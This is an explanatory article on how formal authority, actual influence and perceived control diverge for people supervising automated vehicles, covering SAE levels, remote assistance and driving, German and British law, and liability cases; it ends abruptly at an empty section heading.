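# Perceived and formal control in the human supervision of automated vehicles

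## Formal control, actual influence and the feeling of control

Automated vehicles are road vehicles in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. People still supervise many of them, either by watching the system from behind the wheel or by helping from a remote centre when the software cannot handle a situation. Engineers, lawyers and psychologists mean different things by the "control" such a person has. Three of those meanings matter for safety: the authority the rules give the person, the effect of the person's choices on what the vehicle does, and the amount of control the person believes they have.

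In a hypothetical case, a driverless taxi comes up behind a delivery van parked in its lane. To get past, the taxi would have to cross into the oncoming lane, and its software cannot determine whether the van is about to move. The taxi stops and sends camera pictures to a worker in a distant office, who is asked to click either "wait" or "pass". The worker clicks "pass". The software then runs its own check on the oncoming lane. The taxi pulls round the van if the lane is clear and otherwise stays where it is, even though the worker clicked "pass".

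Formal control is the authority over a vehicle that a law, a standard or the system's design assigns to a human or to the automated system. When a worker advises an automated taxi but the taxi's software drives throughout, the software has formal control. Actual influence is how much the taxi's behavior would change if the worker made different choices. Assessing it requires asking what the taxi would have done if the worker had clicked "wait". Perceived control is how much influence the worker believes or feels they have, and the screen is almost their only evidence of that influence.

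The taxi could do many other things in that street, such as creep forward for a better view, sound its horn, or back up and take another road. The choice set is all the feasible actions. The menu is the part of the choice set that the interface lets the worker express, which here is the two buttons. The vehicle check is the software's test of the worker's answer.

Each kind of control can change while the other two stay the same. Suppose engineers tighten the vehicle check so that it rejects "pass" whenever the van hides part of the oncoming lane, which a van nearly always does. The worker now has almost no actual influence, but their formal role is the same. They also feel as much in control as before, because the screen still shows two buttons and the words "answer received", and they move on to the next request before the taxi does anything.

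The feeling of control can change while the software stays the same. If the screen showed live video of the taxi after each click, under the caption "following your instruction", the worker would feel more in control, though each click would have the same effect on the taxi as before. Formal control can also change by itself. A regulator could rule that whoever approves a pass counts as the driver until the taxi is back in its lane. This could transfer authority from the software to a person without changing the buttons, the check or the worker's sense of what a click achieves.

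In practice, formal control, actual influence and the feeling of control affect one another. A worker who learns that the law now treats them as the driver will probably look more carefully at the pictures and may click differently. The three are independent only by definition, but defining them this way is useful because it stops people from inferring one kind of control from another.

In psychology, Skinner (1996) drew a similar distinction in *A guide to constructs of control*, which sorted more than 100 terms and separated objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Psychologists never settled on one usage, though. Thompson and Schlehofer, in *Perceived Control*, define personal control as the perception that one can get good outcomes or avoid bad ones through one's own actions. By that definition, the worker whose "pass" button has stopped working keeps personal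 control for as long as they believe the button works.

### Who drives at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Much of the vocabulary for formal control comes from SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The standard strongly discourages using the word "control" on its own, because it has too many technical, legal and popular meanings, and because saying that a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that no human has any authority left. It instead describes who performs the driving task. This task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what appears there and planning manoeuvres, but it does not include choosing the destination. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can perform that whole task on a sustained basis, even if only under set conditions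 such as certain roads or fair weather.

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive). Three of them matter for supervision.

At Level 2 the system steers and manages speed, but it recognises only some of the objects and events on the road. The human must handle the rest and is still the driver, so Level 2 technology falls outside the definition of an automated driving system. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task. The human may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when the system issues a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4 no human needs to be ready to take over, and anyone on board is a passenger. If something fails, or the vehicle is about to leave the conditions it was built for, the system brings it to a minimal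 risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state.

The levels also differ in how quickly the system disengages when a human requests it. At Levels 2 and 3, it disengages immediately. A Level 4 system may delay, and its designers may provide no way for a person to take over during a failure, to reduce the risk of a crash.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that stopping, though called a "minimal risk" maneuver, does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven vehicle that lost its connection and braked in a straight line on an urban road with another car behind it. They concluded that this fallback could be unsafe. A supervisor who can only stop the vehicle therefore does not always have a safe option.

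SAE levels describe roles, which people do not always fulfil. A manufacturer assigns a level based on what it designed the feature to do, and no external test can measure it. Under the standard, a Level 2 driver who is reading a book is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the person ready to take over. The levels are therefore a good record of formal control but a very poor guide to actual influence or the feeling of control. They also do not settle legal responsibility, since SAE International calls them technical rather than legal.

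Among automated systems that keep a person in the driver's seat, most of the commercial growth is at Level 2. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's update of the 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with two of its models. The reasons include cost, weak demand and liability, which falls on the manufacturer at Level 3, while the driver stays responsible at Level 2. The hands-free systems now spreading therefore automate much of the driving, even though the person in the driver's seat is formally still driving.

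### Advice from a distance and driving from a distance

The taxi worker is doing what SAE International calls remote assistance. A distant human gives a driverless vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip when its automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. The system performs the entire driving task even while it receives help. In remote driving, a distant human performs some or all of the driving task in real time, including steering and braking, and has the authority to overrule the automated system on both. The British vocabulary of BSI (2023) limits assistance more explicitly by excluding any immediate safety-critical intervention.

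*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance by where the human's input enters the vehicle's processing. The human is assisting if the input feeds the stages that interpret the scene or plan a path, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers and actuators that move the vehicle. The equipment on the worker's desk is therefore not enough to tell the two apart. In the paper's example, a worker with a steering wheel and pedals responds to an unidentified object by steering around it or carrying on over it. The software could use those movements only as a clue to whether the object is harmless, and then drive by itself. That worker would formally be an adviser, despite having most of the bodily sensations of driving.

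Advice can still strongly influence what a vehicle does. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The assistant has not steered or braked, and the decision to drive over the bag was not formally theirs, but in practice they made it.

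### Putting a number on influence

Influence needs a measure if anyone is to compare it with the feeling. Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023), in *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, use one that carries over well to menus. They illustrate the idea with a child who may pick either of two closed hands. If one hand holds a candy and the other is empty, the child's choice makes a difference. If both hold a candy, the child has a choice and no control. To get a number, take every possible pair of options and work out what share of the pairs lead to different outcomes:

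influence = pairs with different outcomes ÷ all pairs

The buttons "wait" and "pass" form one pair. The influence score is 100 per cent if the taxi acts on both answers, and zero if the vehicle check turns "pass" into waiting. If a third button, "hold position", does the same as "wait", there are three pairs, and the taxi behaves differently within only two of them. The score therefore drops to 67 per cent, although there are more buttons. If the check rejects "pass", all three buttons leave the taxi stationary and the score is zero again.

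The measure has an obvious weakness for vehicles because it counts every difference in outcome equally, whether the taxi stops half a metre further on or hits a cyclist. It also suits fixed outcomes better than uncertain ones. For uncertain outcomes, it is often easier to use an older measure, the probability of an outcome after one response minus its probability after another, although Cramer and colleagues criticise this measure for mixing up influence with predictability. Suppose the taxi gets moving within a minute after 80 per cent of "pass" clicks, but also after 70 per cent of "wait" clicks, because most vans soon drive off. Clicking "pass" rather than "wait" then raises the probability of moving within a minute by only ten percentage points. The worker, who sees the taxi move after four in five "pass" clicks, could easily think the effect was much larger.

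Cramer and colleagues also compared people's sense of control with their measure of actual control. They had 496 students choose among letters that stood for a short or a long spell of a boring task, without telling them which letter meant which. Students with two different options rated their control at about 26 per cent on average. Students with two identical options rated it at 3 per cent if asked before choosing and 13 per cent if asked afterwards. With three or more options, ratings no longer differed between students whose options were different and those whose options were identical. Across all the groups, the correlation between rated and actual control was only 0.14. The study shows that people can misjudge their influence even when they can see all the options, but choosing letters in a booklet is too different from working in a control room to indicate much about how large the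 gap would be for a remote assistant.

A supervisor can also lose influence while keeping every option, by not knowing enough to use them. Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled this for firms in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a badly informed superior approves whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. If the superior is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the superior's preference determines the decision with probability E and the subordinate's does so with probability (1 − E) × e.

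Aghion and Tirole's model can be applied to automated vehicles by treating the human supervisor as the superior and the planning software as the subordinate. If the human has properly taken in the scene 30 per cent of the time, and the software has a workable plan 90 per cent of the time, the software in effect decides 63 per cent of cases, even though the formal rules are unchanged. Aghion and Tirole say that overload and urgency, among other things, shift real authority to the subordinate, and vehicle supervisors can expect to face both often. The analogy fits a Level 2 driver better than the taxi worker, because the model assumes that the superior can always overrule the subordinate, whereas the taxi's software can reject the worker's instructions.

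### Four mismatches

The table gives one example of each of the main ways in which the three kinds of control come apart.

| Mismatch | Example | Who formally drives |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control with little influence | A worker clicks "pass" and the taxi sets off. The van had just left, and the taxi would have set off after "wait" too. | The automated driving system |
| Having influence without feeling it | A worker labels a van in a photograph as "parked" and never sees what follows. The label makes the taxi overtake. | The automated driving system |
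| Holding formal responsibility with few usable options | A Level 2 driver looks up half a second before the car reaches a barrier, too late to brake or steer clear. | The human |
| Having large influence while formally only advising | A remote assistant reports that the object ahead is an empty bag, and the vehicle drives over it. | The automated driving system |

Mismatches like these matter because people act on the control they think they have. A Level 2 driver who feels that the car can handle everything will look away from the road, and SAE International expects user-monitoring systems to serve mainly as a countermeasure to such misuse, including over-reliance. Similarly, a remote assistant who trusts the vehicle check to catch mistakes may answer quickly and carelessly. But Shi and colleagues note that when an assistant declares an area drivable, the software may ignore an object it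 had already detected there, and its collision avoidance may suffer. The assistant's advice can therefore weaken the check that the assistant is relying on. Shi and colleagues conclude that the assistant must keep watching whenever the advice takes a vehicle outside the conditions it was designed for.

People who misjudge their influence can act too late or not at all. A driver who overestimates what late braking can achieve will brake too late. A worker who has seen the software reject answers all week may not send one that would have mattered.

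Blame can also be hard to assign after a crash. In the taxi case, the log would show that a human clicked "pass" and that the taxi pulled out. Unless the company also recorded what the software would have done after "wait", nobody can tell from the log how much the click contributed. The worker may feel guilty for something that would have happened anyway, or dismiss something they caused. The company may also repair the wrong part. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium has published an industry best practice for training and assessing remote assistants, which also covers interface design (AVSC, 2026). Better training improves the assistants' answers, but that will not change what the taxi does if the vehicle check turns every answer into the same stop.

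## How control is assigned and transferred

A person and an automated driving system can divide the driving in four main ways. In traded control, either the human or the system drives, and control passes from one to the other. In shared control, both act on the vehicle at the same time, for example by applying force to the same steering wheel. The other two are remote driving and remote assistance. The table shows how an exchange usually runs in each arrangement.

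| Arrangement | Who starts the exchange | Who proposes an action | Who can refuse it | Who executes it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traded control | The system, by requesting a takeover, or the driver, by taking over unasked | Nobody proposes a manoeuvre; the system only asks for a driver | Neither is supposed to; if the driver does not respond, the system stops the car | The system until the takeover, then the driver | The driver is driving, or the car has stopped |
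| Shared control | The driver, by switching the function on | Both, continuously, through their steering inputs | Either can push against the other | Both | The driver switches the function off |
| Remote driving | The vehicle, by requesting a driver, or the remote driver | The remote driver, sometimes guided by a path the vehicle displays | The remote driver can ignore the path; software may block an input that would cause a collision | The remote driver | The remote driver hands back to the system, or the connection fails and the vehicle stops |
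| Remote assistance | The vehicle, by asking for help, or an assistant who notices a problem | Either | Both | The automated driving system | The manoeuvre is complete, or the vehicle stops |

### Taking over from the system

Level 3 systems use traded control. The system first issues a request through sounds, lights or vibration. The driver responds by looking up and taking hold of the wheel or pressing a pedal. The system keeps driving until it detects this response and then stops steering and braking. For several seconds, the driver's hands can therefore be on the wheel while the software is still steering.

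Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, whoever switches on and uses a Level 3 function legally counts as the driver throughout, even while the car steers itself. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts them. The prompt must come early enough for the driver to take over, but the Act doesn't specify a number of seconds.

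UN Regulation No. 157, which sets international technical rules for Level 3 lane keeping, requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after a request to take over before beginning a stopping manoeuvre if the driver does not respond, except in a severe failure. By April 2026, Germany's motor transport authority had approved two systems that meet the regulation, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

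The Road Traffic Act also requires the driver to take over without a request as soon as they notice, or should notice because of obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function no longer hold. Suppose a driver is watching a film when loud hail starts to fall, and the system, which cannot cope with hail, issues no request. The driver should take control at some point, but no signal marks that moment and the car's log will not show it. After a crash, a court would have to decide what was obvious to a driver who was legally allowed to look away from the road.

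Drivers can also take over by accident. If any touch on the wheel disengages the system, a driver who brushes it with a knee may leave the car with nobody steering. But if the system ignores light touches, a driver who wants to swerve has to overcome it first. Regulation No. 157 therefore requires an input to the wheel to exceed a threshold of force and duration before it overrides the automatic steering. This prevents most accidental takeovers, but drivers cannot see the threshold, and someone who pushes slightly too gently may think they are steering when they are not. SAE International's rule that Level 2 and Level 3 systems disengage immediately when a human requests it also leaves open what counts as a request.

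At Level 2, a driver may take back only part of the driving. In some cars, pressing the brake switches off both the automatic steering and speed control, while turning the wheel switches off only the steering. Pressing the accelerator typically overrides the speed control and leaves the automatic steering on. A driver who turns the wheel to avoid something may believe they have taken over the whole car while the software is still controlling its speed.

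### Steering together

Shared control avoids the sudden handover by keeping both parties active. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, a review of more than 200 works, give the simplest way to combine their inputs:

steering applied = λ × driver's input + (1 − λ) × system's input

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the driver steers alone, and at 0 the system does. Suppose a driver turns the wheel 10 degrees to avoid a pothole while the system is steering straight ahead. If λ is 0.4, the car receives a command for 4 degrees.

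In this formula λ directly measures the driver's influence, since each further degree from the driver changes the command by λ degrees. This measure holds only for an instant, because the system also reacts to where the car has gone. If the system's intended path still runs over the pothole, it will steer back towards that path, and over a few seconds the driver may move the car much less than λ alone would indicate.

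Designers can fix λ or let software adjust it according to the driver's state. A car that lowers λ when the driver seems tired shifts authority gradually, without a request or confirmation. A person using such a steering aid at Level 2 keeps the formal legal role of driver at every value of λ, including 0.1, where the software's input counts nine times as much as theirs.

The steering hardware determines what the driver can feel. In what Wang and colleagues call direct shared control, the driver and the system turn the same steering wheel, so the driver feels the system's force. In indirect shared control, the driver's wheel has no fixed link to the road wheels. Software estimates the steering angle the driver wants, then applies its own, which may be different. The driver could hold the wheel at 10 degrees and not feel that the car was turning by 4.

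### Remote driving

Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), an ordinance that expires at the end of November 2030. It makes the remote person the legal driver for as long as they are steering the vehicle or obliged to steer it, so someone who lets go of the controls too early remains the driver. A remote driver may not drive two vehicles at once, and needs training in transmission delays and how to compensate for them.

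The ordinance also has a term for the influence that such a driver lacks. *Fahrtverzug*, roughly "travel lag", is the distance in metres that the vehicle covers without the remote driver's control because of the delay in sending data. The delay has two parts: the time for a camera picture to reach the driver's screen, and the time for a command to travel back to the steering or brakes. If they add up to more than 0.2 seconds, the driver must slow down until the lag distance is no longer than it would have been at 0.2 seconds:

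lag distance = speed × delay

adapted speed = original speed × 0.2 seconds ÷ delay

At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.2 seconds, a remotely driven vehicle travels 2.78 metres before a command based on the latest picture can take effect. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 40 km/h to keep that distance the same. The distance is small compared with the nearly 14 metres that any driver, remote or not, covers at 50 km/h if they need one second to react. But a driver in the car knows roughly how it responds, while a remote driver may not notice that the delay has grown. The control desk must therefore display the measured delay and a stopping distance that includes it.

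A remote driver does not always have full control of the vehicle. Shi and colleagues describe on-board software that can block steering inputs likely to cause a collision. The vehicle may also display a recommended path over the camera image for the remote driver to follow manually. The driver never formally approves this path and can depart from it, but the vehicle has done much of the planning.

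The connection can also fail when nobody is able to drive. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated vehicle that reaches roadworks it was not built to handle and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the data connection degrades halfway, the operator can no longer control the vehicle properly. The automated driving system cannot be relied on to stop it safely either, because the vehicle is outside the conditions the system was designed for. The law may still name a driver at that moment, but that driver has no usable way to drive. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself, using a dedicated system.

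### Remote assistance

In remote assistance, the automated driving system keeps control of the driving while a remote operator helps it decide what to do next. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms of this help. The vehicle may propose a manoeuvre for the operator to approve or reject, or the operator may suggest one for the vehicle to carry out. The operator may also just identify an object that the software could not classify. Operators who are watching can offer help unasked, but Wolf and colleagues prefer that the vehicle request it.

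In the arrangement Shi and colleagues describe, the vehicle can still check, replan or override whatever the assistant sends. A manoeuvre therefore needs approval from both, while either can usually keep the vehicle where it is. This is reasonable for a taxi waiting behind a delivery van, but much less so for one stopped on a railway crossing, where an assistant who could see a train coming might be unable to move the taxi.

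Some commands fit neither remote driving nor remote assistance well. An operator might release a parked vehicle to begin its trip, order a safe stop, switch off the automation or sound the horn. Wolf and colleagues call these "remote intervention", in which the operator overrides the automated system without driving the vehicle or cooperating with the system.

### The 2026 proposal for a common definition

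Engineers and regulators use these terms inconsistently. "Remote management" covers remote driving, monitoring and assistance in a paper for a UN working party, but other researchers exclude driving from the term. SAE International's definition of "remote driver" includes someone sitting inside the vehicle, away from the driver's seat and its controls, whereas British guidance defines the remote driver as someone outside the vehicle.

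In 2026, Shi and colleagues proposed a common definition that separates assistance from driving by where the human's input enters the vehicle's processing. They divide this processing into three stages. At the Sense stage, the software locates the vehicle, identifies the objects around it and predicts their movements. At the Plan stage, it chooses a behavior such as waiting or overtaking, then a path, then a speed along that path. At the Act stage, controllers operate the steering, throttle and brakes to follow the plan. Human input counts as driving if it is used at the Act stage, and as assistance if it is used only at Sense or Plan.

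The worker could help the taxi past the delivery van in four ways. Under this definition, labelling the van as parked is an input to Sense, while clicking "pass" or drawing a line around the van for the taxi to follow is an input to Plan. The worker who draws the line is still only assisting, even though they have chosen almost the exact path. They would be driving only if they turned a wheel that directly controlled the taxi's steering.

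An investigator can apply this test by examining the software, so a company could not turn remote driving into assistance by calling its drivers "advisers". The test does not measure influence, and Shi and colleagues do not offer it for that purpose. The worker who draws a line may have more influence over what the taxi does than a remote driver whose steering inputs the software keeps blocking.

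The stop button is hard to classify. Shi and colleagues list switching off a defective vehicle among their examples of remote assistance, while Wolf and colleagues count it as intervention. Under the three-stage test, a button that makes the software look for a safe stopping place is an input to Plan, but one wired to the brakes is an input to Act. Pressing the second kind would therefore count as remote driving, which seems an odd description of a single press.

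Software without separate stages is also hard to classify. Some automated vehicles use one large neural network to turn camera images into driving commands. Brettin and colleagues hold that such a network must still contain the usual capabilities implicitly, but an investigator might struggle to find where in it a worker's message stopped informing a plan and started controlling the wheels.

### German law: the vehicle proposes and a human releases

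Germany passed its law on driverless vehicles in 2021. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. To address this requirement, Germany created the role of technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a human who does not drive. *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a set of slides from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, lists "no driver", "no remote driving" and technical supervision in line with the convention among its starting points.

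Section 1d of the Road Traffic Act defines the supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres. Sections 1e and 1f set out how a release works. Suppose the taxi could pass the van only by crossing a solid line, which traffic law forbids.

1. The taxi puts itself into a minimal risk condition, because it could continue only by breaking traffic law.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres and sends the supervisor data for judging the situation.
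3. The supervisor evaluates the proposal and decides whether to release it.
4. If the supervisor releases it, the taxi carries out the manoeuvre itself.

Under section 1f, the supervisor must release a manoeuvre once the vehicle has displayed it, unless the manoeuvre would endanger traffic or the data are insufficient for them to judge the situation. They cannot refuse simply because they would prefer the taxi to wait.

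The Act has another procedure for problems not caused by traffic law, such as a scene the software cannot handle. In these cases, it is enough that the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre and the vehicle can carry it out by itself. This gives the supervisor more scope, but the vehicle must check each specified manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition instead of performing it.

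Under German law, the supervisor or a passenger can deactivate the vehicle at any time, and the vehicle must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The supervisor therefore has a much firmer power to stop the vehicle than to move it. An amendment of May 2026 left these tasks unchanged in the version published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz.

Shi and colleagues classify the technical supervisor as a remote assistant because the vehicle always performs the driving task and must be able to check what the supervisor sends. They add that the vehicle must not use the supervisor's messages at the Act stage. Germany has also allowed remote drivers since December 2025, but they have a separate role with its own rules.

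The Act also requires the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, to store the number and times of released manoeuvres and any commands sent to the vehicle from outside. The list of required data does not expressly include what the vehicle would have done if the supervisor had refused a manoeuvre, so an investigator could face the same gap in the evidence as in the taxi case.

Experience with the system is limited. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that on 27 April 2026 no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating permit, so the Level 4 vehicles then on the roads were operating under test permits.

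### Britain, California and the United Nations

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. On a plain reading, a remote worker who continuously watched one taxi, ready to brake, could stop it from meeting this definition even without touching the controls.

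The Act creates three main roles. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. A user-in-charge sits in the vehicle and could take control but is not driving. A licensed operator oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the vehicle drives itself. They lose this immunity if they take over or fail to respond in time to a request to do so. A person in the driver's seat of a vehicle that is driving itself would therefore not be responsible for the driving in Britain, although they would still be the driver in Germany. The British government aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

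California's vehicle code defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the autonomous technology to engage. The state's 2018 testing rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles has since moved to revise, defined a "remote operator" as someone outside the driver's seat who engages and monitors the vehicle and can talk to its occupants. The definition allowed but did not require the ability to drive or stop the vehicle, so a remote operator could have full remote controls or be able to do little more than watch and talk.

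International rules for vehicles that need no driver are newer. Regulation No. 157 covers only one kind of Level 3 function. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in general and passed it to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations.

### Who takes the blame

Formal roles can make people responsible for things they could hardly affect. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of a complex automated system can take the moral and legal blame for its failures, despite having had only limited control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

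In Germany, the technical supervisor who approves an automated vehicle's manoeuvre would be the easiest person to find after a crash, even though the vehicle devises the manoeuvre, selects the data that the supervisor sees and makes the final check. The log records the supervisor's approval, and the authorities may collect the supervisor's name and qualifications.

German liability law reduces this risk. It presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault unless they show that they took proper care. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that this presumption does not apply to the technical supervisor, who is liable only for a culpable breach of their duties. A remote driver is a driver within the meaning of the Road Traffic Act, so the presumption presumably applies to them. If so, an employee who stopped advising a vehicle and began to steer it from the same desk would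 be in a much weaker legal position if it crashed.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury considered how to divide blame between a driver and a manufacturer. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. While he was reaching for his dropped phone, his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car ran past the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

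In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at 129 million dollars, of which Tesla's share was about 43 million, and added 200 million dollars in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The case fits Elish's argument only in part. McGee had far more influence than the operators she had in mind, because he could have kept his eyes on the road and braked. His formal role also did not protect Tesla from liability. The jury assigned him most of the fault but ordered Tesla to pay most of the damages. The verdict supports a narrower claim, that a company may share responsibility when a driver expects more of its system than the system can do. It is one jury's decision about a Level 2 car,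 and a case involving a remote assistant who never had a brake pedal would be different.

Elish's argument also does not justify leaving roles undefined. If the law assigned no roles, the developer could blame the worker's click, the worker the software's proposal, and the operating company both. An injured person would have to prove who caused what, using data that the other parties held. Insurers already have this problem. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that insurers often fail to recover money from manufacturers for lack of proof, because the systems are complex and access to their data is limited.

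Germany deals with this by separating compensation from blame. The keeper is liable for damage the vehicle causes in operation, whether or not anyone was at fault, and the injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The cap on compensation for personal injury is 10 million euros for automated driving, twice the usual amount. A victim can therefore be paid without first establishing whether the supervisor's click made a difference. That question still matters when a court decides whether the supervisor was negligent, or when an insurer tries to recover its costs.

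*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, calls for the law to let a company be the technical supervisor, a role now restricted to natural persons. Bitkom argues that this would make tasks easier to divide and fleets easier to expand. It could also place more responsibility on those who control the working conditions, since a company can decide how many vehicles each worker handles and how long they have to answer, which the worker usually cannot. But there might then be no particular person who feels obliged to look carefully at the pictures before releasing a manoeuvre. Bitkom proposes clearly assigned operational roles within the company, and the change would be safe only if one of those roles carried that duty.

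## How a supervisor's choices narrow without a transfer of control

A remote worker helping a stopped taxi keeps the same formal role throughout, but the number of things they can make the taxi do may fall from five to two, or to one. No handover occurs when an option disappears. Options can disappear because of what the vehicle senses and sends, how its software words the question, what the menu contains, what happens by default, how much time the worker has, and how the vehicle checks and carries out the answer.

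### From the scene to the executed action

A worker can choose an action only if they can tell that it is possible. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), remote assistants for the company's driverless taxis see live video from the car's exterior cameras, which they can rewind, and a three-dimensional graphic of what the software detects. If the software misses an object, it won't appear in the graphic, so the assistant has to spot it in the video. In the parked-van case, the best plan might be to reverse and take the next street, but the taxi's cameras cannot show whether that street is open. A worker without a map would probably never consider that route.

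The worker may also never receive a question. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's assistants do not continuously monitor vehicles and respond only to requests from the driving system. If the software confidently misjudges a scene, it sends no request, and the worker has no influence regardless of the options the interface provides.

The wording of a request limits the answers a worker can give. In one of Waymo's examples, a car reaches an unusual arrangement of traffic cones, and the assistant has to confirm which lane the cones are meant to close. Taken literally, that question does not allow the answer that the whole road is shut. In the case of the parked van, a worker who is asked "Is the van parked?" supplies a fact, and the software draws the conclusion. If the question is "Should the taxi pass?", the worker judges a single manoeuvre. The worker could suggest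 another route only in reply to a question like "What should the taxi do?"

Some menus let a worker express much more than others. A Waymo assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, propose a path. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser et al., 2025) compared three menus in a simulation where 23 people guided up to four vehicles at once through roadworks. Participants chose among paths the system offered, placed waypoints, or drew a path with the mouse. They clearly preferred choosing among the offered paths and found it the most usable method, though less satisfying, and they resolved the fewest requests when drawing. At the standard zoom, a vehicle needed at least three inputs with offered paths, seven with waypoints and ten with drawing, so the study cannot separate the benefit of a narrower menu from the benefit of fewer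 inputs.

The default is what the vehicle does if no answer arrives, and a stopped taxi usually stays stopped. A worker who doesn't answer because they are unsure, busy or disconnected therefore in effect chooses "wait". Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that stopping as a fallback assumes surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

A supervisor can lose an option for lack of time while its button is still on the screen. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a human a request to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers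 came late, which added to the congestion. An assistant who reached a delayed request could still click "go", but only after the car had been blocking the junction for a while.

Waymo reports a typical one-way connection delay of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A one-minute wait for a free assistant would be 240 times as long as the delay from abroad, so staffing matters far more than the network here. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That is enough when few cars need help at once, but if 5 per cent of the fleet sent requests together, those 70 people would have 150 to handle. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that software agents achieve little by passing a decision to a person who lacks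 the context, time or expertise to make it, and that repeated requests for approval are themselves a burden.

After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This should shorten the queue. It also leaves the assistants fewer decisions to influence, though their formal role has not changed.

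The vehicle then checks the worker's advice. Waymo's driving system can use or reject the advice, and may stop despite it. The system also keeps updating its view of the scene while it waits, so it may solve the problem before the answer arrives. Checks of this kind tend to work in one direction, so a taxi will often wait after the worker clicks "pass", but it would be strange for it to pass after the worker clicks "wait". An observer who sees the taxi pull out can therefore be fairly sure that the worker clicked "pass", but can infer little about what the worker wanted if the taxi stays put.

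Even after an answer is accepted, the software still sets the timing, the speed and the gap to the van. It can also undo the input of a driver inside the car. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator where the automated steering was heading for a motorcycle. Under traded control, drivers gained full authority over the steering by applying more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel, which is a light push. Once their torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually took the steering back, so the car could return to its old path if a driver swerved and then relaxed.

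To isolate steering, George and colleagues fixed the speed at 50 km/h and gave participants no working brake or accelerator. The participants had the role of a Level 2 driver but could not brake, which is the most obvious way to avoid a crash.

### Options lost to earlier actions

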